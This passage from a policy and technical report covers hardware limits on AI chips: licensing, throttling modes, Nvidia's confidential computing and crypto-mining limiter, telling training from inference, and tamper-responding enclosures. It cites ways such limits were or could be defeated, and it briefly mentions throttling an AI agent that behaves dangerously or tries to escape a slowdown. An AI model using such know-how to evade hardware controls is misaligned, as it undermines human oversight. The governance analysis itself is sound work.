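Supporters of licensing had a partial answer. CNAS had argued in 2024 that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. A back door is hidden, whereas the seller of a licensed chip would tell the buyer about the licence. Petrie's designs also contain no "off" command for a hacker to send. To shut down a data centre, a hacker would have to block its licences for days, giving the operator time to get them another way.

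That deals reasonably well with secrecy and casual sabotage, but not with control. Reber's point about phones stands, because the owner of a phone decides when to wipe it, while the owner of a licensed chip has no say in whether the issuer renews the licence. It makes little difference to a Chinese company with an American issuer whether the issuer switches the chip off or lets the licence lapse.

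The H20 needed no operating licence, so the dispute shows that American proposals alone were enough to cause trouble for it. It is weaker evidence that licensing would drive away Nvidia's Chinese customers. CSIS notes that Beijing had already used earlier export controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chipmakers, and it would probably have continued to do so whatever American researchers wrote. Buyers in other countries may be a better test. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or dropped purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried that America could control it through its software. Rising costs were another reason, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

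Whether buyers accept a licence depends on what they can get without one. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes stricter export rules for less secure chips and lists Offline Licensing among the features that could qualify a chip for better treatment. A buyer whose only alternative is no chip might well accept the licence. But since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has been willing to approve sales of the H200 to China with no such feature, which leaves Chinese companies little reason to want a licensed chip and Nvidia little reason to build one. Nvidia has been more open to having chips report data. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it has acknowledged that sending "limited telemetry", including a chip's location, would be technically possible.

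If Chinese customers rented AI chips from a cloud company, the company could cut off their access without any change to the chips. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) recommends renting as an alternative to selling the H20. The cloud company would keep the chips, so they would not need to resist tampering by their owner. CSIS regards the cloud as a loophole at present, because Chinese developers can rent American chips to train leading models, and it wants cloud companies to verify their customers and monitor high-risk work. A Chinese customer who rented would depend on an American company's goodwill as much as one with a licensed chip, but would not have paid for the hardware.

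## Modes that slow a chip or restrict its workloads

An operating mode can slow everything a chip does, as might happen after its licence expires. It can also slow one kind of work, such as running a language model, without slowing others, such as weather simulation. Or it can let the chip run at full speed but only with approved software. A manufacturer could set any of these modes before selling the chip to a buyer who is allowed to use it only for certain purposes.

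A mode that slows all work is the easiest to build, because the chip needs no information about its workload and GPUs already have circuits that change the clock speed to save power. But this mode slows lawful work as much as forbidden work. To slow only one kind of work, the chip must either recognise it or restrict something that it needs more than other work does. To run only approved software, the chip needs a check that the owner cannot bypass.

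### Nvidia's confidential-computing setting

Nvidia's H100 already has a confidential computing mode, which can be switched on to protect a cloud customer's code and data from the company that runs the machine. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* describes three settings. With the mode off, the chip works normally. With it on, hardware firewalls keep the rest of the server out of the GPU's protected memory, and the system encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor. The chip also disables its performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. The third setting, for developers, turns the counters back on so that programmers can find out why a program is slow.

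The operator changes the setting by sending a command and resetting the chip. The firmware then erases the memory and sets up the firewalls. Programs can run after the customer's software has checked an attestation report. A regulator's operating mode would need much of this, including a setting that survives a restart and a signed report of that setting.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, covers about 4.2 million register fields through which the server could communicate with an H100. With the mode on, 99.78 percent of them returned only zeros, but 1,042 still returned something else. Nvidia does not publish what these fields do, and the analysis includes a request that the company explain why they have to stay open.

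The mode does not restrict what the customer computes, and its drawbacks only inconvenience a customer who wants to train a model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the mode on and off, on a server with eight B200s. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, and training on all eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent. Arithmetic was just as fast with the mode on, and the whole training slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between chips. Some software that had not been adapted to the mode lost 30 to 40 percent. According to Nvidia's operations guide, some programming functions and developer tools don't work in this mode.

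To serve as a limit, the mode would also have to be controlled by someone other than the machine's operator. The operator currently chooses the setting, which makes sense for a privacy feature but is useless for restricting an owner. Confidential computing could even hinder a regulator, since it disables the same performance counters that Ansari considers using as a meter.

Attestation comes closer to a mode that admits only approved software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments could use it when they test one another's models. Only code that both sides had approved would run, and neither side would see the other's secrets. One side might withhold the model's parameters, and the other its test questions, until an attestation report showed that the agreed code was in place. This works because each side needs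 something the other can withhold. When a developer trains its own model on its own data, no other party has that leverage, so the chip itself would have to refuse unapproved programs.

Today's chips don't do this. Secure boot covers only firmware, and an owner can easily replace ordinary software, as Petrie and Aarne point out. In confidential mode, the driver signs each kernel before sending it to the GPU, but it does so on the customer's behalf. The signature therefore shows that nobody altered the kernel on the way, but not that anybody approved it.

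If a regulator's signature were required instead, the regulator would have to examine whole programs, because training and inference share many of the same kernels. Researchers constantly write new kernels and would have to wait for each approval. A cloud service that runs the same few models for months could probably tolerate the delays, but a research laboratory probably could not.

In the August 2025 edition of its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia extends its exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks to the newer Blackwell chips.

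### The limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has also sold chips that slowed mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were competing with gamers for graphics cards. Miners computed enormous numbers of hashes, trying to find one that earned a reward, so their income depended on the hash rate, the number of hashes a card could compute per second.

Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that drivers for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia also launched a separate line of mining cards that could not display graphics.

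The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021. The next month, Nvidia released a driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*), and withdrew it.

In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the company's partners would label these cards "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers knew what they were getting. This version was harder to avoid because the cards' firmware required a recent driver, so owners could not go back to one without the limiter, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

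Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining held for about a year, though some mining software recovered 70 to 80 percent of full speed within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*. On May 7, 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could remove the limit completely on some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. NiceHash recovered 90 percent of full speed on two cards that had a newer version of the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

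Nvidia dropped the limiter in October 2022, when Ethereum no longer used mining and the limiter had little purpose. In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a related currency. The new driver raised the card's rate from 75 to over 103 million hashes a second, but mining was by then unprofitable at either speed.

Miners and the companies that wrote software for them defeated this limiter without any state's help, to earn a bit more from each card. Once the software existed, anyone with an affected card could download it, so the work needed for the attack did not grow with the number of cards. Rohlf worries that the same could happen with licensed AI chips. Checking signatures would not have caught Nvidia's own mistake in March, because the driver did come from Nvidia.

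Mining should also have been easier to recognise than AI training. Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same function, because the rest of the network checked the answer. AI training has no such check, so a developer can change the batch size, the number format or the design of the model, and the result may be just as useful. A limiter would have to recognise all these variations, including some that nobody had thought of when the chip was made.

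The comparison isn't entirely fair to limits on AI chips, because Nvidia built its limiter quickly, put much of it in drivers, and had only a commercial reason to defend it. A version in fixed circuits might have lasted longer, but it would also have been much harder to correct if it misidentified a workload.

### Recognising training from measurements

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliably telling training, inference and non-AI work apart as an open problem. Results are good when users cooperate. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. In April 2026 he could find no systematic test against users trying to disguise their work.

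Two studies have since tried this. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses telemetry, the measurements a chip reports as it runs. Its dataset contains 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads. Of the training workloads, 59 are disguised as inference or as something other than AI. The overhead of classifying workloads depends on the telemetry used. Another classifier, WAVE, reads more detailed counters and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but it adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent overhead, so at the upper end an hour's work would take more than two days.

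Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured GPUs from outside, with a probe that senses changes in electric current. Gargiulo collected 930 five-second recordings from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training was particularly recognisable at the optimizer update, when, in each step, the software changes the model's parameters.

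Gargiulo then used another 680 recordings to test four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of the four, a detector prepared with the other disguises but not the one being tested still caught at least 99 percent of the training, a better result than the history of the mining limiter would suggest. The detector caught a smaller share with the fourth disguise, and Gargiulo does not present the four as a comprehensive test.

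This level of accuracy is useful to an inspector but risky in an automatic limit. An inspector who gets a false alarm can ask the operator what was running, whereas an automatic limit would slow a permitted workload before anyone could check. A chip that classified its work every five seconds would make 17,280 decisions a day, and at an error rate of 3 percent more than 500 of them would be wrong. Averaging over several hours would remove most random errors, but it would not help if the chip consistently misclassified an unusual program.

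Unlike a chip, an inspector can also get temporary access to a state's code. Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to classify a state's workloads from power consumption and similar measurements alone. They thought it would be more feasible if the state gave inspectors this access, because they could then record correctly labelled examples from the same data centre.

### Slowing language models through the chip's memory

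A chip can selectively slow a workload without recognising it, by cutting back a resource the workload depends on. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, Princeton University, July 2026) simulates this approach. The team mainly wanted a milder response than shutting down the whole chip when an AI agent starts to behave dangerously. The same circuits could also enforce a licence.

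The approach relies on language models answering prompts in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all of the prompt's tokens together. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading its parameters again for each new token. Operators usually serve many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user.

The two phases put very different demands on a chip. The simulated prefill processed 4,096 tokens at a time, and the decode 128. Each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate, or two operations, per token. If it occupies two bytes, then

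operations per byte of parameters = 2 × tokens ÷ 2 = tokens,

or 4,096 in prefill and 128 in decode. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read between about 1.6 and 2 trillion bytes from its main memory, depending on the version. It therefore needs roughly 150 to 200 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Prefill offers far more than that, so arithmetic sets its pace. Decode offers less, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory.

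The L2 cache sits between the main memory and the computing circuits, and is a smaller, faster memory for data in current use. Each block of computing circuits also has a small "shared memory". Ma and colleagues simulated an A100 and tried ten ways of restricting these parts. They cut a size, speed or bandwidth to as little as one eighth of normal, or made a delay up to eight times as long. The table gives the loss of speed at the most severe setting for six of the ten.

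| Restriction | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache sends data at one eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| One eighth of the accesses to shared memory | 63% | 17% |
| On-chip network at one eighth of its clock speed | 87% | 59% |
| Main memory at one eighth of its clock speed | 60% | 68% |

A loss of 80 percent means the work takes five times as long. A small cache slows prefill because the computing circuits use the same data again and again. When the cache has only an eighth of the space, new data replaces old data before the chip has finished with it, and the chip has to fetch the old data again from main memory. Decode reuses much less data, so cache size hardly affects it.

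A slow cache has the opposite effect, slowing decode more than prefill. During prefill the chip nearly always has other calculations to do while it waits for the cache, but decode involves too little arithmetic to fill the wait, so the circuits sit idle.

Ma and colleagues kept the first four restrictions and set aside the clock speeds in the last two rows because these affect too many kinds of work.

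All four are cheap to build. The team counts the cost in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. An A100's cache has 40 banks with 16 sections each, and a table of which sections stay open at each of eight levels takes

16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120 flip-flops.

To lengthen the delay, each bank needs room to hold one request of 256 bits and an 11-bit counter:

(256 + 11) × 40 = 10,680 flip-flops.

Limiting the cache's sending rate takes 10,400 flip-flops, and restricting shared memory takes none. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, the mode that needs the most would use about 320,000 of the A100's 54 billion transistors. That excludes the circuit that checks whether an order to slow down is genuine, which raises the same questions about who signs that an operating licence does.

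Each restriction switches on within one clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. With restricted shared memory, prefill settled in about 5,000 cycles. With a smaller cache, it took about 80,000 cycles (about 57 microseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz), because data in the closed sections stays usable until the chip replaces it. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which seems to be a unit error. Both settling times are very short compared with the time it takes to run a large model.

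To check the effect on other work, the team simulated six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics. The cache restrictions slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model kernels. The shared-memory restriction also slowed them far less, except for one program that repeatedly updates each point in a grid from its neighbours, as many physical simulations do. By contrast, disabling some of the chip's computing cores slowed nearly everything.

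These results are promising, but the six programs are small samples from Nvidia's own collection, run at their default settings. A full-scale simulation with far more data might depend on the cache as much as prefill does. The effect also depends on how an operator groups requests, because a decode batch of more than about 500 to 1,000 tokens starts to behave like prefill. A regulator who wanted to slow all language-model work would therefore have to restrict both the size and the delay of the cache.

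Nobody has built the mechanisms, and all measurements of their effect come from simulations of the A100, a chip from 2020. Ma and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold on newer chips, which use the same kinds of memory, though the percentages may change. They also estimated the effect on three complete models, including DeepSeek-V3, by simulating individual kernels and adding up the times, and got similar results.

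The study's larger gap is in security. It assumes that an attacker with physical access to the chip cannot alter the circuits, and that no software can reach the controls. The second assumption is reasonable for an AI agent trying to escape a slowdown, but the first leaves out the hardest part of the problem when the attacker is the chip's owner. An owner who accepts the restriction can still regain the original speed by using five times as many chips, unless something limits the number of chips too.

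### Chips that run models but cannot train them

The Princeton team did not simulate training. Training processes many tokens at once, as prefill does, so a smaller cache would probably slow it in much the same way. The restriction therefore cannot slow training without also slowing prefill on long prompts, which a chip for running models has to do well.

Some proposals call for inference-only chips, which could run AI models but would be unable to train them, or would train them very poorly. Governments could then allow widespread use of AI while closely monitoring a smaller number of training chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this moderately feasible, with one to four years of development, and list it among the mechanisms that need an early start. They also warn that people could repurpose existing inference chips for training.

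Training and inference do differ in several ways that a designer could use.

| | Training | Inference | Why the difference may not last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About six operations per parameter for each token | About two | Both consist mainly of matrix multiplications |
| Memory | Parameters, gradients and other working data | Parameters and a record of each conversation | Long conversations with many users also need a lot of memory |
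| Number format | Traditionally 16 bits or more | Often 8 or 4 bits | DeepSeek trained V3 mostly at 8 bits |
| Communication | Gradients | Prompts and answers | Newer training methods communicate rarely |

Training and inference use similar arithmetic. Of the six operations in training, two calculate the model's prediction, as in inference. The other four, also matrix multiplications, work backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change. A chip that multiplies matrices quickly enough to process long prompts therefore has most of what it needs for training.

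The H20 is better suited to inference than to training, with only 15 percent of the H100's processing power, but it can still train models. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, so training on H20s costs more. A chip designed to be worse at training would raise that cost further, but each reduction in training performance also slows prefill.

Restricting number formats looked like a more promising way to prevent training a few years ago. If training had always needed 16-bit arithmetic, a manufacturer could have left those circuits out of an inference chip. But DeepSeek made 8-bit training work because it is faster and takes less memory, and other developers have the same commercial reason to try still smaller formats. A regulator relying on this kind of limit would therefore be working against most of the industry's engineers.

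Pod limits use the difference in communication. Scher and Thiergart, who give a limit of 128 chips as an example, regard them as especially promising, partly because they need only minor changes to existing technology. But pod limits restrict groups of chips rather than individual chips.

Reinforcement learning, already a problem for pod limits, may be a more lasting difficulty than any of these. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers, which an inference-only chip could do without breaking its limit. The developer would need ordinary chips only to update the parameters.

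## Enclosures, sensors and erasure against physical tampering

Every limit described so far needs physical protection, except a limit that a manufacturer imposes by leaving circuits out of the chip. A Fixed Set relies on private keys that must stay secret from everyone outside the pod. A licensed chip needs an accurate meter, and a guarantee processor has to stay on the accelerator's only data path. IFP writes that without protection in the hardware itself, "numerous low-cost methods exist" to undermine security and monitoring.

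Private keys must stay secret, but a meter, or the public key a chip uses to check its licence, only has to stay unaltered. This difference affects the choice of response to tampering, because erasing a chip's keys stops an attacker only if the chip cannot work without them.

### Evidence, resistance and response

A numbered seal that breaks when someone opens a server is a simple tamper-evident design. A circuit board inside a block of hard resin is tamper-resistant. A tamper-responding design detects an intrusion and acts on it, as IBM's security cards do when they erase their keys. Many devices combine all three.

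Petrie and Aarne consider evidence of tampering sufficient when an owner only wants to prove how it has used its chips. A guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an attacker can extract a key or bypass the networking limit.

### Seals, meshes and sensors

A seal only shows that the joint it covers has been opened. If intruders can obtain an identical seal, they can replace the broken one, so manufacturers number their seals or use marks that are very hard to reproduce. One such mark is a clear coating with reflective particles scattered through it at random. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and later compares the photograph with the coating. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed tags of this kind for arms control.

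A seal or coating does not show entry through another side of the case, or changes made before it was applied. Someone also has to inspect it to discover tampering. Cameras, which data centres typically already have, can reveal tampering sooner.

A mesh is a pattern of fine conductors inside the walls of an enclosure. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Breaking or disturbing the conductors changes the measurement and sets off an alarm. A mesh can cover every side of a device and trigger a response within milliseconds.

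Other sensors inside the enclosure can detect abnormal voltage, radiation, laser light, and temperatures that are extreme or change too fast. Petrie and Aarne suggest having many sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system at a single point. They also describe an experimental alternative that detects foreign objects entering the enclosure by measuring changes in how radio waves travel inside it. That prototype had been tested only with metal probes.

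Meshes don't detect attacks that leave the enclosure's walls intact, such as those that exploit a firmware flaw. They also don't stop information from leaking through a chip's power use. They need electricity to work, so the enclosure needs a battery for when the machine is unplugged.

### Keys made from random variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) makes a key from small random differences between objects that are supposed to be identical, and needs no battery. The usual kind uses a chip's memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending mostly on tiny manufacturing variations, so every chip has its own pattern. The chip turns this pattern into a key each time it starts, and the key is not stored anywhere while the power is off.

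This protects a key but does not register an intrusion. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) discusses a kind that does both, because the key comes from the enclosure's mesh:

1. The device measures small variations in capacitance across the mesh.
2. It corrects the measurements for noise and derives a key from them.
3. It uses this key to decrypt the other keys it needs.
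4. If someone has damaged the enclosure, the measurements differ, the device derives the wrong key, and the other keys stay unreadable.

Error correction can hide damage. Warmth also changes the capacitance, so a device that tolerated no change would lock itself on a hot day. But if the designer allows for ten errors because ordinary temperature changes can disturb ten measurements, damage that disturbs only eight will go unnoticed.

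Petrie and Aarne point out further limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. The key is also exposed inside the chip during use, so the designer has to make the circuits that handle it impossible to reach without destroying the PUF. Losing the key disables an accelerator only if the accelerator needs something the key decrypts. A manufacturer could encrypt the firmware, but a single leaked copy of the firmware might then unlock every chip of that model.

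### Erasing keys and blowing fuses

Erasure depends entirely on the sensors that trigger it. It can be very fast because the device has to erase only one small key. Larger secrets can be stored in ordinary memory, encrypted with that key, so they become unreadable when the key is erased. Erasure does not remove copies that somebody made before the sensors triggered it.

Erasure also does little to protect a limit that has no secrets. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's off-switch proposal contain only a public key, so erasing the chip's other keys would not make the blocks any better protected. The enclosure would have to damage the chip to stop an attacker from using it.

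Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip in response to tampering. Capacitors that charge during normal operation could release a destructive voltage into the chip, and a manufacturer could probably add them to existing boards. Antifuses start out disconnected and connect permanently under a high voltage. Thousands or millions of them throughout a chip could make it unusable, but the designer would have to include them from the start. The third method, a reactive material that burns on the chip's surface, is more experimental.

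An enclosure that only erases keys should also reveal the intrusion, so that nobody keeps trusting the device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send an "all OK" signal, with an investigation whenever one is missing.

### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The American standard FIPS 140-3 offers a scale for comparing these protections, with each level adding to the requirements of the one before. It covers cryptographic modules, which are devices that store and use keys, and federal agencies must follow it when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. The physical requirements come from an international standard, which AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) summarises.

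| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, and a covering that hides the inner workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through its openings, carries individually identifiable seals, and erases unprotected secrets when it detects tampering at a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults |

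An ordinary accelerator board with exposed components would probably reach only level 1 for physical security. A limit that has to withstand tampering by a determined owner needs something like level 4.

Even level 4 does not guarantee security. The standard itself, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It describes the main goal as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. Whether a module meets that goal depends on what it protects, and the ability to train a leading AI model may be worth far more to a state than the secrets in a typical module.

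### IBM's security cards

The most mature tamper-responding products are hardware security modules, small computers that hold keys and do cryptographic work for a larger machine. Banks, for example, use them to process card payments. IBM has sold modules in card form since 1997, and in November 1998 one of them received the first level 4 validation under the original version of the standard.

The 4770, a recent model described in IBM (2023), has a level 4 rating under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. A tamper-detecting envelope surrounds the electronics. The card stops and waits after a "soft" event and destroys its secrets after a "hard" one.

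| Condition | Card stops until it passes | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 0°C in operation | Below −38°C, even in storage or shipping |
| Heat | Above 83°C in operation | Above 90°C, even in storage or shipping |
| Supply voltage | Moderately too high, or too low | Far too high |
| Battery | – | Below 2.4 volts |
| Broken envelope | – | Always |

After a hard event, the card clears its key memory in less than a millisecond. It can never start again, because its start-up program needs the erased secrets. The signing key that proves the card's identity is in ordinary flash memory, encrypted with a key from the key memory.

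A bank can tolerate this severity because the card can export the bank's working keys in encrypted form for storage elsewhere. A false alarm may then require only a replacement card and some work. The bank also wants the protection to work because the keys are its own, whereas the owner of a limited accelerator may want it to fail.

High ratings are also rare and temporary. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale in April 2025 with the top rating. They came from IBM and one other company, and neither had published much about how its protection works. NIST's *Certificate #4079* shows that the 4770's predecessor, the 4769, has moved to the historical list because its validation expired.

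### The flexHEG enclosure

The flexHEG proposal would apply the same approach to AI chips. As Petrie and colleagues outline it, one enclosure would hold the accelerator, all of its memory and the guarantee processor. Several accelerators could also share one enclosure and guarantee processor. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secrets on both kinds of chip, including the private key that signs claims about the accelerator's work. The enclosure could also blow large numbers of microscopic fuses in the accelerator.

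The fuses are there for enforcement, since an attacker who no longer cares about signed claims might otherwise still have a working accelerator.

This enclosure is still only a plan. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* identifies cooling and fast links as particular obstacles because both have to cross the enclosure's boundary.

### Heat, coolant and cables

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne, and Nvidia rates the later Blackwell Ultra at up to 1,400 watts. IBM's card draws its power from a standard expansion slot, which supplies at most 75 watts.

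The difference affects where a mesh can go. Suppose that a mesh in ordinary plastic film, 0.1 millimetres thick, covers the whole device, and that all the heat has to pass through it. The film makes the inside hotter than the outside by

power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area).

Plastic film conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. For a card of 75 watts in a case with 100 square centimetres of surface, the difference is

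75 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 4°C.

For a B200, whose silicon covers about 16 square centimetres, it is

1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375°C.

The accelerator would shut down or fail long before that. A layer directly on the chip therefore has to be far thinner or conduct heat far better, but most materials that can insulate a mesh's wires from one another conduct heat poorly.

The alternative is to put the cooling equipment inside the enclosure as well, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this. For air cooling, the wall would need openings, perhaps filled with a metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. Radio sensors could check that the foam's shape had not changed. For liquid cooling, which Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks require, pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate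 in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant crossed the boundary.

All of these openings would be fairly large for a whole rack. At 1,200 watts each, 72 accelerators produce about 86 kilowatts of heat. Cooling water that warms by 10°C would have to flow at roughly two litres a second to carry that heat away.

Data also has to cross the enclosure's boundary. IBM's card has one main connection to its host computer and a few minor ones. Nvidia joins the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack to their switches with more than 5,000 copper cables, about 70 for each accelerator. An enclosure around a single accelerator has to let all of its cables through without leaving room for anything else. The chips should also encrypt the data they send, since anyone could tap a cable outside the enclosure.

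An enclosure around the whole rack avoids most of this, because the NVLink traffic stays inside and only the network traffic would need encryption. NVLink carries up to 130 terabytes a second in a Blackwell Ultra rack, according to VentureBeat. The network carries about a ninth as much.

### Repairs, false alarms and shipping

An enclosure is most secure if it is never opened after it is closed, but large groups of accelerators have frequent failures. At the rate Meta reported while training Llama 3.1, a rack of 72 would have about seven GPU problems a year, or 36 in five years. If every problem were permanent, half the accelerators would be lost by then. If only one in ten were, a handful of spares inside the enclosure would be enough.

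Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares in this way, as makers of solid-state drives do with memory. They expect this to work better in Nvidia's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between others. If spares can't cover a failure, technicians need an authorised way to open the enclosure, and an attacker could try to pass off tampering as maintenance.

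The cost of false alarms depends on how the enclosure responds to them. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure has a 0.1 percent chance per year of destroying its contents by mistake. The company would lose about 100 accelerators a year. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that is a loss of $4 million a year on hardware worth $4 billion, which seems tolerable.

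If each enclosure held 72 accelerators and had the same 0.1 percent chance, the average loss would be the same, but a whole rack would be lost at once. A rack-sized enclosure would probably also have more false alarms, since it has more wall and more sensors.

Alarms with a shared cause are the greater danger. If the cooling failed in a large hall, thousands of enclosures might overheat within minutes and all set off their tamper alarms. IBM's approach of stopping first and erasing only under more extreme conditions would help, but its two upper temperature limits are just seven degrees apart, and a busy accelerator can run at around 80°C in normal use. Designers would have to set new limits for AI chips and test them through years of ordinary breakdowns.

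An enclosure with active sensors also has to stay powered while it is shipped from the factory to the data centre. For IBM's card, a flat battery counts as an attack and destroys the card. Under the same rule, accelerators held too long at customs could arrive unusable. Switching the sensors on only after delivery would avoid that, but would leave the chips unprotected during the journey, when smugglers are likely to get hold of them. A PUF in the enclosure seems better suited to this stage, because it needs no power and still reveals damage at the next start-up.

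### Chip, board, rack or building

These constraints pull in different directions, so the choice of boundary is a compromise.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Protection can start early in the supply chain, and tampering takes advanced laboratory tools | All heat and data have to cross the boundary, and the chip's manufacturer has to do the work |
| Board or tray | Can also enclose the network card and guarantee processor, and may fit existing accelerators | Coolant and fast links still cross the boundary |
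| Rack | Fast links stay inside, and the enclosure can follow standard dimensions | Breaking one enclosure gives access to 72 accelerators, and repairs are frequent |
| Building | The accelerators need no changes, and staff can repair them | Whoever controls the building controls the protection |

Boundaries can also be nested. Petrie and Aarne recommend surrounding an enclosure on the chip itself with a larger one, which would make it harder to bring the tools needed for tampering close enough.

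The most detailed plans for protecting whole buildings aim to stop the theft of AI models. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, draft requirements for withstanding attacks by the most capable states, assuming the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Visitors would enter through double doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another, and people in the most sensitive areas would work in pairs. Shielded racks would contain the radio emissions of the machines that process the most valuable models. Even inside such a building, the draft calls for tamper protection around each accelerator's computing circuits and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation.

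RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers designed only to run trained models and protected against the same class of attacker. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. Each part would have only the features it needs, and engineers would check the most critical components with mathematical proofs.

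This design is less flexible because the software is fixed, outside connections are limited, and few people may enter. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. It argues that developers could build such centres today with proven technology, a claim nobody can yet make about a level 4 enclosure for a B200.

However, both plans rely on the operator to defend the chips. Guards and locked doors do not restrain an owner who employs the guards and has the keys. Building security could enforce limits on chip use only if someone other than the owner controlled access, such as an international inspectorate, or if the restricted user were a cloud customer who never entered the building. It also would not prevent tampering with smuggled chips.

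AI developers may pay for some of that protection for their own reasons. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights (a model's learned parameters) eighth in importance among measures for AI security. Its designers would have to solve many of the same problems with heat, cables and repairs. But a developer who buys the module to keep thieves out will probably want to be able to open and service it, and protection that enforces a limit on the developer's own chips could not allow that.

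## How far the protection holds, and what inspections add

Nobody has built a level 4 enclosure for a data-centre accelerator, so there is no public record of how well one would resist a determined owner. The closest evidence comes from the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in server processors, which researchers have repeatedly broken.

### The record of processor TEEs

Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single program. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, the software version of a computer that cloud customers rent. The information on the failures below comes from Ansari's review, the makers' bulletins, press reports and a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog. The years given are years of publication.

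| Year | What failed | Did it take physical access? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Intel SGX, several times: protected secrets leaked | No |
| 2023 | Intel SGX: protected secrets leaked again | No |
| 2023 | AMD SEV-SNP: software could corrupt a protected virtual machine | No |
| 2024 | Intel TDX: the isolation of virtual machines broke down | No |
| February 2025 | AMD's check on microcode, a processor's lowest-level instructions: unauthorised versions could pass | No |
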